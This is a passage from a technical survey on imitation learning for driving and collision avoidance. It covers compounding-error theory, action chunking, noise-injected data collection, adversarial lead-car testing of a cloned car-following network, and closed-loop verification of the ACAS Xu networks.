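For driving in CARLA, the expert was a hand-written feedback controller, and the networks received a map-like view from above. In the easier task, this view included the planned route. The training data consisted of about 1,900 frames from a single route. Machado and Antonelo tested three trained copies of each network, each on ten new routes. Both diffusion methods lasted the full 3,000 steps on every route, while squared-error cloning averaged 83% of the steps.

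In the harder task they hid the route, so that the same junction appeared in the data with different turns. The training set grew to 34 routes and about 16,200 frames. The table gives the average distance driven before an infraction, in simulator units, for the best version of each network:

| Town | Squared error | Plain diffusion | Diffusion-2BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town | 124.9 | 51.9 | 304.7 |
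| New town | 70.6 | 165.7 | 384.0 |

Plain diffusion did worse than squared error in the training town, so being able to represent both turns was not enough by itself. The combined method's lead is large, but the results are inflated because they are the best among many saved versions, and each version's average is noisy, coming from only five drives. The tests also ignored red lights and stop signs.

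The study offers little direct evidence about collision avoidance. Machado and Antonelo left moving traffic to future work, and their networks controlled only steering and throttle, with no brake. Diffusion was also too slow for a controller that acts ten times a second, taking about 0.32 seconds per decision, compared with 0.05 for squared error on the same computer. A car that samples a new action at every step could alternate between holding its speed and braking hard, so a practical system would have to keep each sampled action for several steps.

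### How well offline error predicts driving

Engineers could choose between copies without test-driving them if the action loss were a good guide to driving. Codevilla and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 45 networks, each measured at up to eleven points during training. They computed the correlation between offline steering error and the share of trips completed in the new town. A correlation of 0 means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect straight line.

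The correlation between squared error and success was 0.39, so squared error accounted for about 15% of the variation in success. The correlation was 0.61 for absolute error and 0.65 for a cruder measure that counts only how often the network confuses left, straight and right. These correlations were calculated after dropping the worse half of the networks by each measure, which probably lowered them, since very bad networks are easy to recognise.

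The choice of test frames mattered more than the formula. The correlation for squared error rose from 0.39 to 0.77 when the test frames also included images from two cameras angled 30 degrees to the sides, which resemble the view from a car that has strayed. Two of the networks had similar errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The crashing network made a large, brief mistake in a turn, which barely changes an average over thousands of frames. All 45 networks only steered while the expert worked the pedals, so the study did not measure missed braking.

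Aich and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 with 82 versions of TransFuser, which also controlled speed and drove longer routes in traffic. The left-straight-right measure had a correlation of only 0.22 with the driving score. They got 0.69 with a measure that gives more weight to frames where the network was unsure. To find those frames, they switched off random parts of the network and checked how much its output varied. They also tuned how this measure combines several errors, so 0.69 may be too high. A correlation of 0.69 still leaves about half of the variation in driving score unexplained.

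Simple path error seems no better at predicting driving performance when the systems compared have different designs. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven systems and found a rank correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few systems. Across eight systems, a score that checks each planned path for collisions, road edges and progress had a rank correlation of 0.90 with driving score. However, its collision component alone reached only 0.45, and the system with the best safety components came only fifth in driving. Wang and colleagues attribute that ranking to penalties for slow driving, although they also say that the test protocol behind those results reports speed infractions separately. In CARLA, Aich and colleagues found the same kind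 of score less informative than their own.

Offline error is more useful for ruling out a very bad copy than for choosing between good ones. Among the five systems in *DriveE2E* (2025), the one with the largest path error also drove worst, but the one with the smallest did not drive best. *LaWanle* (2026) cites tests on 28 kinds of dangerous events in which better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better driving.

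The strongest evidence that open-loop loss tracks driving performance comes from the robotaxi company Waymo. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025) compares networks of one design that differ only in scale. As training compute grew, both the open-loop loss and the number of failed 30-second simulations fell. It argues that earlier studies found no such link because they compared systems that differed in many other ways at once. This is plausible, and it supports using the loss to track progress within one design. However, a simulation could fail because of a collision or because the car progressed much faster or slower than the human driver, so the falling total doesn't show how quickly collisions declined.

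*Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* scores safety separately from path error. Its models' path error fell by about 12% with each doubling of the training data, but the gains in closed-loop safety slowed between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. The two tests used different scenes, so the comparison is rough. The paper suggests that further safety gains may depend more on which situations the data contain than on the amount of data.

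## How small errors grow when the network drives

A network's error rate on recorded states does not determine how badly it drives. After one wrong action, the car may drive poorly for only a tenth of a second if it returns to the kind of state that the recordings cover, or for the rest of the drive if it does not. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that in the worst case the amount of poor driving grows with the square of the drive's length.

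### The quadratic bound

Their setting is simpler than real driving. At each of the T steps, the learner's action either matches the expert's or counts as a mistake. Each step also has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 whenever the car is dangerously close to another. The error rate ε is the learner's average probability of a mistake per step, measured on the states the expert visits.

The bound comes from asking how much the first mistake can cost:

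1. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the expert's states. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most ε_t, the error rate on the expert's states at that step.
2. In the worst case, every step from then on costs 1. That adds T − t + 1, which is never more than T.
3. Summed over all steps, the extra cost is at most T × (ε_1 + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε.

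A 15-second drive at ten decisions a second has T = 150 steps. If ε = 0.001, the bound on the average number of unsafe steps per drive is 150² × 0.001 = 22.5, or 2.25 seconds out of 15. If each mistake made only its own step unsafe, the average would be Tε, or 0.15 steps.

Some learners reach the full 22.5 wrong steps per drive. Suppose a learner makes a mistake on the first step of 15% of its drives, makes no other mistakes on the expert's states, and never recovers. Its average error rate over 150 steps is 0.001, but it averages 0.15 × 150 = 22.5 wrong steps per drive. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the drive instead, the average is about 10.8, because a mistake halfway through affects only the second half. That is still about 70 times the 0.15 wrong steps of a learner that recovers at once.

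Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem and cite a simpler example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. The formula for this example fits a sequence of two symbols where one wrong prediction makes all the later ones wrong, until another mistake cancels it. With the same T and ε, the program makes an average of 10.3 wrong predictions, compared with 0.15 if somebody corrected its input after every step.

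### When the growth is only linear

Ross and colleagues also prove a linear bound, cTε. Here c is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. (They call it u, which is the lead car's speed in the car-following example.)

The proof replaces the expert's decisions with the learner's one at a time. For example, a drive in which the learner makes the first ten decisions and the expert makes the rest differs from one in which the learner makes only the first nine in who makes the tenth decision. The learner gets that decision wrong with some probability, and a mistake adds at most c unsafe time steps. Adding up these differences, from no learner decisions to T of them, gives a total of at most cTε. With c = 1, the bound for the 15-second drive is 0.15. If each mistake leads to a full second of unsafe driving before the expert corrects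 it, c is 10 and the bound is 1.5.

The ε in the linear bound is the error rate on the states the learner reaches, but behaviour cloning minimises the error on the expert's states. A very low action loss therefore doesn't guarantee linear growth, even if the expert could recover from any mistake. To lower the error on the learner's states, engineers need training data from those states, which DAgger collects.

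The choice of training states can greatly affect how well a network drives. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *DriveMLP*, trained the same small network in different ways on recorded city driving. In simulations where other traffic reacted to the car, it scored 32.36 out of 100 after behaviour cloning and 86.51 after closed-loop training. Compounding error probably explains only part of the gap, since a cloned network can also learn misleading correlations from the recordings.

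In collision avoidance, c depends heavily on the situation. If the car ahead is 40 m away and moving at the same speed, the expert can recover from one weak braking command within seconds. If the gap is barely longer than the stopping distance, the same command can make a crash unavoidable, and c is then the cost of everything that follows. Because c is a maximum over all the states the learner may reach, a few such states are enough to bring the bound back to T²ε.

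### Whether an error shrinks or grows

Counting mistakes ignores their size. Control engineers usually follow the size of the deviation instead, and the simplest model of it takes one line:

next error = a × error + δ

Here δ is the new error that the network adds at each step, and a is a growth factor (not an acceleration). Starting from zero, the error after T steps is δ × (1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1)). For T = 150 this gives:

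| Growth factor a | Error after 150 steps | If δ is 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20δ | 2 cm |
| 1 | 150δ | 15 cm |
| 1.05 | about 30,000δ | 30 m |

The last figure isn't realistic, because the model applies only to small deviations and the car would have left its lane or hit something long before the deviation grew that large. The table also assumes that δ always has the same sign. If the signs are random, the errors partly cancel, and the typical result at a = 1 falls from 150δ to about 12δ. At a = 1.05 it is still about 4,700δ.

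The car-following rule can produce all three kinds of behaviour if one of its numbers changes. Its acceleration is 0.1 × (g − 5 − 1.5v) + 0.5 × (u − v), where g is the gap, v the car's speed and u the lead car's speed. Suppose that the lead car holds a steady speed and that the gap starts 1 m too short:

| Weight on the gap term | Approximate growth factor per step | Gap shortfall after 15 s |
|---|---|---|
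| 0.1 (the rule) | 0.975 | 6 cm |
| 0 | 1 | 1 m |
| −0.1 | 1.02 | 12 m |

With a weight of zero, the car matches the lead car's speed but doesn't respond to the gap, so nothing corrects the shortfall. With a negative weight, it brakes less as the gap gets shorter.

All three controllers can have an action loss of exactly zero. If the recordings contain only steady following, then g = 5 + 1.5v and v = u in every frame, so all three controllers command zero throughout. Real recordings contain some disturbances, which reveal the correct weight, but recordings of calm traffic contain few.

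A driving task resembles the case a = 0.95 when the controller keeps measuring a deviation and corrects it in the right direction, as in ordinary lane-keeping or car-following. It resembles a = 1 when nothing measures the deviation. A car that replays a fixed list of accelerations is an example, because a speed error at the start stays until the end. (Its position error then grows steadily as well.)

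The growth factor can exceed 1 for several reasons. The network may respond in the wrong direction in states that the recordings don't cover, or it may correct so late and so strongly that each swing is larger than the last. Some vehicles are also inherently unstable. When a car reverses with a trailer, for instance, a small angle between the two keeps growing unless the driver steers to correct it.

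### A loss that removes the horizon

For years, researchers took the T² bound as a reason to prefer methods in which the expert keeps correcting the learner. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that behaviour cloning has a much better guarantee if it is trained with the log loss. For each recorded frame, this loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the network gives to the expert's action. Minimising it selects the policy that makes the recorded drives most likely.

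Suppose that a drive can earn at most R points in total, that n recorded drives are available, and that training chooses among N candidate policies. With 95% confidence, the learner's expected score then falls short of the expert's by at most

8R × ln(2N/0.05) / n

The horizon T does not appear in the bound. Suppose a drive earns 1 point if it ends without a collision and 0 otherwise. With a million candidate policies and 10,000 recorded drives, the copy's collision rate exceeds the expert's by at most 1.4 percentage points, whether the drives last 15 seconds or an hour. If every safe step earns a point instead, the maximum score R equals T, and the possible shortfall grows linearly with T, to about 2.1 steps in a 150-step drive.

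The proof relies on the fact that the learner and the expert pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at some point in a drive is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. Training on the expert's drives can limit this chance, and the limit also holds when the learner drives. The learner loses nothing on a drive with no disagreement and at most R on any other drive.

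The figure of 22.5 steps calculated above is still correct. A copy with ε = 0.001 may disagree with the expert in up to 15% of its 150-step drives and may lose up to 150 points in each. But the log loss reduces the amount of data required. The older analysis guaranteed a per-step error rate of about ln(N)/n, which had to be multiplied by T to cover a whole drive. With the log loss, ln(N)/n limits the chance of disagreement over the whole drive, so the same guarantee needs about 150 times fewer recordings at T = 150.

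The theorem requires that one of the candidate policies be exactly the expert and that the same network act at every step. If a separate policy acts at each step, the number of candidates multiplies and the dependence on the horizon returns. Experts that act at random are also harder to copy, and if every step counts towards the score, the number of drives needed for a given accuracy can again grow with T².

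A hand-written rule fits most of these conditions better than a human driver does, because it's deterministic and usually the same at every step. Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and found that longer episodes did not make the copies worse relative to their experts. They also prove that letting the expert correct the learner can't improve on this guarantee in general, but say such corrections probably help in practice, for instance when no candidate policy matches the expert exactly.

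### Why continuous actions are harder

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, reach a far more pessimistic conclusion. They construct tasks in which the expert is smooth and deterministic, and disturbances die out both with the expert in control and with no one in control. Even so, the learner's error in closed loop exceeds its error on the recordings by a factor that grows at least as fast as 1.05^T, up to a ceiling. At T = 150, 1.05^T is about 1,500. The result applies to every training method that uses only the expert's recordings and produces a smooth policy with no memory and no state-dependent randomness.

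The core of the construction is small enough to check by hand. The state has two coordinates, and in the critical region the recordings vary only one of them. They contain no information on how the expert would respond to a deviation in the other coordinate. Let k be the learner's response to such a deviation. Choosing one of the construction's constants conveniently, there are two possible systems:

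- In system A, each step multiplies the deviation by k + 1.4, and the expert uses k = −1.4.
- In system B, each step multiplies it by k − 0.9, and the expert uses k = 0.9.

Each expert removes the deviation in a single step. But the recordings from the two systems look identical, so they can't be used to tell which system the learner is in. The two multipliers differ by 2.3 whatever the value of k, so at least one has an absolute value of 1.15 or more, and no k works for both systems. Doing nothing would be safe in either system, but it wouldn't match the expert in the recorded coordinate.

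This is a more severe form of the problem of the unknown weight on the gap term. Simchowitz and colleagues trained networks on one of their difficult systems and found that the networks performed worse in closed loop as training went on, even though their loss on held-out recordings fell, and that all the learned policies did worse than random commands.

If the system is unstable without the expert, they prove that the error can double at every step until it reaches a ceiling, whatever kind of policy the learner uses. This stronger result requires enough state dimensions, but the number needed grows only with the logarithm of T.

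The two papers are consistent, because Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the learner to reproduce the expert's actions exactly, with high probability. That is possible when the expert chooses among a few options. The CARLA expert with four target speeds comes close to this.

An exact match isn't possible for an acceleration that can take any value. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learner can estimate a simple continuous function to within 1/n from n examples and still have zero chance of hitting the exact value at a new point. If only exact matches count as correct, a copy that is off by 0.001 m/s² everywhere is wrong at every step, so ε = 1. The T²ε bound is then useless, because it allows 22,500 unsafe steps in a drive of 150 steps.

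Dividing the accelerations into bins makes exact matches possible again but leaves a rounding error, which acts like the δ in the one-line model. With bins 0.1 m/s² wide, the error is up to 0.05 m/s², which is harmless at a growth factor of 0.95 but serious at 1.05.

The exponential result describes a worst case, and many continuous tasks are easier. Foster and colleagues' walking robot, for example, has continuous actions, but its error did not grow with the horizon. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the error stays limited if the car and the learned policy together form a stable system. Engineers could check this stability if they knew the dynamics.

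An engineer who trains a network in a simulator to copy a hand-written rule usually has the simulator's equations of motion and can run the rule in any state. The engineer can therefore avoid the proof's two main obstacles, unknown dynamics and a fixed set of recordings, but plain behaviour cloning uses neither advantage.

### Committing to several actions at once

With action chunking, the network outputs the next several actions at once, and the vehicle carries out some or all of them before the network receives a new state. This interrupts the loop through which the network's wrong responses enlarge an error, though it seems risky because the vehicle can't respond to anything unexpected while it carries out those actions.

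In a simplified example, suppose the network's response can triple a deviation each time it replans, and the deviation otherwise shrinks by 10% per step. The deviation gets smaller overall if there are at least eleven steps of shrinking between replans, because 3 × 0.9^11 is about 0.94, but it can grow if the network replans more often.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If disturbances die out without feedback and the chunks are long enough, the total deviation is at most a constant times the error on the recordings, however long the task lasts. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of the constants that describe the system's stability. The guarantee applies when the vehicle executes the full chunk, but not when the network predicts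 many actions and the vehicle uses only the first.

Chunking helps only when the stability condition is met. It raised success rates on a simulated robot-arm task, where a low-level controller pulls the arm towards each commanded position, but performed very badly on a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback.

A car controlled through acceleration commands doesn't meet the condition. If it is 0.5 m/s too fast when a chunk of accelerations begins, it is still 0.5 m/s too fast when the chunk ends, and the gap in front of it has been shrinking throughout. If the network instead outputs a path, and a conventional controller steers and accelerates the car along it, deviations from the path shrink within the chunk. How fast they shrink depends on the controller's gain, which is how strongly it responds to a given deviation. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) includes this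 gain in its theory of how a cloned policy's errors spread.

Longer chunks also delay the response to other traffic. A chunk of eight actions at ten per second lasts 0.8 seconds, and a car at 20 m/s covers 16 m in that time. But replanning frequently is risky too, as the results from the busy Frankfurt intersection showed.

Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that chunking helps because the policy acts on older states, in which less error has accumulated. They consider smooth systems in which a policy that acts on the current state can have an error of order 2^T × ε. With chunks of k actions, the error is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k) × ε. They prove the same bound for a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step from the state k steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many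 decisions as an ordinary one, so having fewer decisions can't explain the improvement.

These bounds are too large to be useful for predicting a real drive. At T = 150 and k = 10, they fall from about 10^45 × ε to 4 × 10^15 × ε. For systems that track commanded positions closely, Lazzati and colleagues give smaller rates, of order T² × ε for the ordinary policy and T²/k × ε for chunked or delayed ones.

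Experiments by Lazzati and colleagues only partly support the delay explanation. Across 90 simulated robot-arm tasks, the success rate was 68.9% for policies that predicted one action at a time, 89.2% for those that predicted chunks of actions, and 94.0% for delayed policies. On a harder task, hanging up a tool, chunking succeeded 75.2% of the time and a fixed delay only 51.6%. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the delayed policy's rate to 71.8%. The researchers conclude that a chunked network also works like an ensemble, because it learns to predict the same action from several earlier moments.

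Part of the benefit of chunking comes from human habits, such as pausing before a change of direction. A policy that receives only the current state can't tell how long the pause has lasted. A rule without memory has no such pauses, so a copy of it should gain less from chunking. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that the best number of actions to execute depended more on whether the expert had memory than on compounding error. With only 100 demonstrations, though, committing to several actions was best even for a memoryless expert, which suggests that compounding error matters most when data are scarce.

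Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether small errors die out by themselves. In twelve simulated robot-arm tasks, Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the following actions unchanged, and measured how far the arm moved from its original course. Over 24 steps, the deviation clearly shrank by at least half in 0% to 5.5% of the states and clearly grew to at least double in 3% to 31%, depending on the task and the source of the states. In the rest, the change was smaller or too uncertain to classify.

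Deviations rose quickly and then levelled off, so a single growth factor describes these tasks only roughly. Measured over only eight steps, growth was fast enough to count as unstable in 40% to 85% of states. Letting the network replan at every step often slowed the growth, but it almost never turned a growing deviation into a clearly shrinking one. All twelve tasks involve robot arms, so the percentages may not hold for cars. The method would carry over easily, since it needs only a simulator that can restart from a saved state.

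### Spreading out the training data

Simchowitz and colleagues' negative result depends on recordings that never vary in some direction. They also prove that plain behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert keeps the system stable and its states at every step after the first are spread smoothly over all directions. The closed-loop error is then at most of order T times the error on the recordings, plus a term for the poorly covered edges of the data. For car-following, the gap, the car's speed and the lead car's speed must therefore vary independently. Recordings in which the gap is always 5 + 1.5v don't meet this condition, regardless of length.

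Drivers rarely produce such variety on their own, but engineers can add it. Zhang and colleagues analyse a simple method in which the expert chooses an action, the vehicle executes it with a random disturbance added, and the recording keeps the expert's original choice. At the next step, the expert responds to the disturbed state, so the recording also includes how it recovers. They prove that the error again grows at most in proportion to T for smooth systems that are stable with the expert in control, even if unstable without it.

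The method works because the network's errors, like the random disturbances, enter through the actions. The disturbances therefore push the car furthest in the directions in which the network's own errors would grow fastest, so the training data vary most where variety is most useful. The expert does not have to label states from the learner's own driving. In the experiments, the method did about as well as DAgger on a simulated running robot, with all the data collected in advance.

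The recorded action must be the expert's clean action, before any disturbance is added, because a network trained on disturbed actions also copies the noise. In the running-robot test, training on disturbed actions was catastrophic at a noise level where training on clean actions improved performance. The data must also include some undisturbed drives. Otherwise, the expert's normal course is never recorded exactly, and an error remains that depends on the size of the noise.

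Adding noise is easy when the demonstrator is a hand-written rule, because a program can disturb the car and still save the rule's exact command. In the car-following example, the recordings would then contain gaps that are slightly too long or too short, and the network could learn the weight of 0.1 from the rule's response to them. But small, fast disturbances don't move a car far. Adding a new random value between −0.5 and +0.5 m/s² to the rule's acceleration ten times a second typically makes the gap deviate by only about 25 cm. Holding each value for a second would roughly triple that. This noise teaches the network to correct small deviations, but the data still never includes a gap of 15 m where the rule would keep 35 m.

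Hoffmann and colleagues drew training states at random and ran the expert on each one, which covers such gaps directly. The theorem on spread-out data concerns states along the expert's own drives, so it doesn't strictly apply here. Random sampling serves the same purpose, though, and lets the engineers control the range of states.

### Rules with switches

Most of these guarantees assume a smooth expert, but avoidance rules are often not smooth. In the intersection rule that Wu and colleagues copied, the braking command at a 6 m gap jumps by 1.96 m/s² at a time to collision of 1 second, which violates several of the assumptions.

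Zhang and colleagues' chunking theorem and Lazzati and colleagues' bounds require that a small change in the state never changes the command by more than a fixed multiple of that change. A command that jumps violates this condition, because no multiple is large enough at the jump. The results on noise and on spread-out data also require the slope of the command to change gradually. Even the mild car-following rule doesn't meet this requirement, because clipping at −3 and +3 m/s² makes the slope change abruptly.

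The stability condition also fails at the jump. It requires two drives that start close together to stay close, in proportion to their initial difference. But two cars on opposite sides of the threshold differ in speed by about 0.2 m/s after one step, however similar they were before.

A network with a continuous output replaces the jump with a steep slope. If the output changes by 1.96 m/s² across a band of closing speeds 0.1 m/s wide, the slope is nearly 20 m/s² for each m/s. The constants in the guarantees grow with the permitted slope, so a more faithful copy of the switch has a weaker guarantee. A gentler slope keeps the constants small but leaves a large action error around the threshold, where the rule begins to brake hard.

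The exponential lower bound may not apply either, because Simchowitz and colleagues prove it only for smooth learners and show that policies with jumps can avoid it in their construction. Their proof therefore doesn't establish whether a switching copy is safe.

Foster and colleagues' theorem does not require the expert to be smooth, so it would allow the intersection rule any number of jumps. However, it requires the network to match the expert's actions exactly, and the rule's output varies continuously between jumps. The rule therefore falls outside both this theorem and Zhang and colleagues' theory, which assumes a smooth expert. Zhang and colleagues note that model predictive controllers also break this assumption. They expect their results to extend to piecewise smooth experts but have not proved it.

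Engineers could instead remove the jump at the threshold before they copy the rule, but the rule's output would still have corners where it is clipped, and it would still jump when a different car becomes the nearest one.

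## Failures outside the demonstrated states and the tests that find them

The theory of compounding error does not predict how a particular copy will fail, so researchers test the copy in situations missing from its training data. For example, they tested the intersection network in dense traffic after training it only in sparse traffic. In car-following, it is easy to identify which situations the recordings lacked because the state has few variables.

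### A copied car-following driver

In *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages* (2019), Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues trained a neural network to copy IPG Driver, the rule-based driver built into the CarMaker simulator. They set IPG Driver to keep a time headway of 2 seconds behind a lead car on a motorway and recorded about two hours of driving, or 375,000 state-action pairs. The road was always dry, and the lead car drove at 17 to 30 m/s and never braked or accelerated harder than 2 m/s², so the recordings contained no emergencies.

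Kuutti and colleagues trained two networks to copy IPG Driver. Each received the headway, the speed difference, the car's own speed and its own acceleration, and output one number between −1 (full brake) and +1 (full accelerator). Training minimised the squared difference between this output and IPG Driver's pedal position. The deep copy had three hidden layers of 50 neurons and 5,401 parameters. The small copy, which they made deliberately weak, had a single hidden layer of 10 neurons and 61 parameters. The deep copy's mean squared error on held-out recordings was 0.015, which corresponds to a typical error of about 12% of full pedal travel.

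Each copy then drove for ten hours in five-minute episodes, under much harder conditions. The lead car could reach 40 m/s, and the road friction coefficient, which was 1.0 in the recordings, varied between 0.4 and 1.0. About once an hour, the lead car braked at 3 to 6 m/s². The results for IPG Driver serve as a baseline:

| Driver | Collisions | Smallest gap | Average gap | Smallest headway | Average headway |
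|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPG Driver | 0 | 10.7 m | 75.2 m | 1.05 s | 2.55 s |
| Deep copy | 0 | 23.8 m | 57.4 m | 1.74 s | 1.99 s |
| Small copy | 6 | 0 m | 54.5 m | 0 s | 1.88 s |

The study also tested rules that override the network and force the car to brake, and retraining on their interventions. The small copy's figures here are for the network alone. The deep copy ran with the rules on, but they never intervened.

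In ordinary traffic, both copies stayed close to the 2-second headway, even on slippery roads that were absent from the recordings. But the small copy crashed in six of roughly ten emergencies, a problem that its behaviour in ordinary traffic did not reveal. When the lead car braked hard, the small copy began to slow down, then sped up again until it hit the lead car. Kuutti and colleagues attribute this to its small number of parameters.

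They also conclude that the deep copy outperformed IPG Driver, but the evidence is thin. The smallest gap comes from a single moment in ten hours of randomly chosen manoeuvres, and on average the copy drove closer to the lead car than IPG Driver did. Even if the copy does brake earlier in emergencies, that is a copying error, like the small copy's dangerous speeding up, and it was safe only by chance.

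The deep copy's clean record is also based on only about ten emergencies. A driver that crashes in a quarter of all emergencies has a 6% chance of getting through ten without crashing.

### A lead car trained to cause crashes

A randomly driven lead car may take a very long time to expose a weakness in the follower's controller. In *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020) used reinforcement learning to train a second network to drive the lead car so that the follower would crash into it.

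Every 40 milliseconds, this network received the follower's speed and acceleration, the speed difference and the headway, and chose an acceleration for the lead car between −6 and +2 m/s². Its reward at each step was 1 divided by the headway in seconds, up to a maximum of 100. A headway of 2 seconds earned 0.5 and one of 0.1 seconds earned 10, so the network learned to bring the follower as close as possible to the lead car.

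The limits on speed and acceleration kept the lead car's driving plausible. In earlier work without such limits, an adversary learned to race up to its target from behind, and such a crash reveals little about how the target drives.

The adversarial lead cars were tested against two followers, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. The imitation-trained follower is almost certainly the deep network trained to copy IPG Driver, because the 2020 paper cites the 2019 paper as the follower's source and reports the same gaps and headways for the ten-hour test. The 2020 paper lists only three inputs and leaves out the car's own acceleration, but this is probably a mistake in the description.

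For each of four speed ranges, the researchers trained five lead cars against each follower, with 2,500 episodes per lead car. The table gives averages per lead car:

| Lead car's speed range | Collisions with the copy | Episodes until the first | Collisions with the reinforcement-learning follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s | 486.6 | 563 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 799.6 | 245 | 0 |
| 17–35 m/s | 315.2 | 1,031 | 1.2 |
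| 12–35 m/s | 644.0 | 579 | 2.0 |

The lead cars caused 11,227 collisions with the copy and 16 with the other follower, in 50,000 episodes each. The lead cars were trying to cause crashes, so these counts don't measure the crash rate in normal traffic. Even so, in the speed range of the original recordings, they needed an average of 563 episodes, or up to 47 hours of driving, to cause the first collision. It is therefore unsurprising that a ten-hour test without an adversary found no collisions.

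The lead cars settled on different tactics. One repeatedly sped up and slowed down until the follower was close and accelerating hard, then braked as hard as it could. Another slowed right down, accelerated to its top speed, and braked once the follower was racing after it.

Both tactics exploited the same flaw. Whenever the headway was above 2 seconds, the copy kept accelerating to close the gap, even if the lead car was braking and the copy was approaching much too fast. Accelerating at a long headway is correct in steady following. The recordings contained only mild braking by the lead car, so they included few examples of a long headway combined with a high closing speed.

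This flaw probably doesn't fully explain the crashes. Suppose the follower reaches a headway of 2 seconds at 35 m/s, behind a lead car that has already slowed to 17 m/s. The gap is 70 m and the closing speed is 18 m/s, so steady braking at 2.3 m/s² would still prevent a collision. Even at a friction coefficient of 0.4, a car can brake at about 3.9 m/s². So the copy must also have braked too late or too weakly once the headway was below 2 seconds.

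The training speeds ranged from 17 to 30 m/s, which Kuutti and colleagues describe as the followers' training domain. In the tests, however, the lead car could brake at 6 m/s², three times as hard as in the 2019 demonstrations, and the road could be slippery. An adversary limited to braking at 2 m/s² on a dry road would have shown whether the copy could also crash within the conditions it trained on.

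The adversary wasn't tested against IPG Driver, so some of the 11,227 collisions may come from weaknesses the copy learned from IPG Driver. In the ten-hour test, IPG Driver's smallest gap was less than half the copy's.

Judged by the ten-hour test alone, the copy would wrongly have seemed safer than the reinforcement-learning follower. Neither crashed, and the copy's smallest gap was 23.8 m, against 7.8 m for the reinforcement-learning follower. Comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the reinforcement-learning follower also had a memory layer. But it did have an advantage over behaviour cloning, because it trained on the results of its own actions, including the short headway that followed if it accelerated for too long.

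### Searching backwards from a collision

A formal check tries to cover every possible situation instead of sampling some of them. The best-known test case for formal checks of neural networks is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises an aircraft to turn when an intruder comes near. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a very large lookup table. To save memory, they trained neural networks to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space.

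The early prototype has 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 neurons. Once a second, one of them runs, selected by the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. It receives the distance between the aircraft, their relative angles and their speeds, and picks one of five advisories: no turn, a weak turn to either side at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn to either side at 3 degrees per second.

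The table's designers specified how aircraft move and the penalties for near-collisions and unnecessary alerts. They did not write the thresholds for turning, as the designers of a hand-written rule would. An algorithm called dynamic programming derived those thresholds by working backwards in time. For each situation, it used the expected penalties already computed for later situations to select the advisory with the lowest expected total penalty.

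An engineer can see from the car-following formula that it brakes when the gap is short, but has to look up individual entries to learn what the table does. The table is much better training data than recorded driving, though, because it contains an action for every point on a grid that covers the whole operating range. It therefore includes the kinds of emergencies that are missing from the IPG Driver recordings.

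Most early checks of these networks were open-loop. One required the network to command a turn whenever an intruder was directly ahead and approaching. A network can meet this requirement and still steer the aircraft into a collision later.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the closed loop by starting from the collisions:

1. They counted a state as unsafe if the aircraft were at the same altitude and less than 152 m (500 feet) apart, and divided all such states into about 1.27 million small regions.
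2. For each region and each advisory that could have led there, they computed where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded these earlier states to a grid and ran the networks on them. If the networks would have given a different advisory, the aircraft couldn't have reached the collision that way, and the path was dropped.
4. They repeated this for the remaining paths until none was left, or until one reached back to a distance of more than 18.5 km, where the system is not yet active.

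If every path dies out, the rounded system cannot cause a collision from any starting point. If a path survives, Bak and Tran replay it with the original networks and no rounding. When the replay ends safely, they search again on a finer grid.

The tests made the task as easy as possible for the networks, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that followed every advisory at once, and an intruder that flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found collisions, usually in less than a minute.

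In one case, the networks turned the aircraft back into the intruder's path when it was already moving away. In another, the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision, just as the relative angle passed from −180 to +180 degrees. These angles describe the same direction, but the network receives them as two very different numbers, so Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the failure.

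All of these cases involve speeds within the training range, so full coverage of the training states did not make the networks safe. But Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the original table, so some of the faults may come from the table itself. In one case, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came within range and still could not get clear. For this case they suggest extending the system's range, which would change the system's design rather than how the network copies it.

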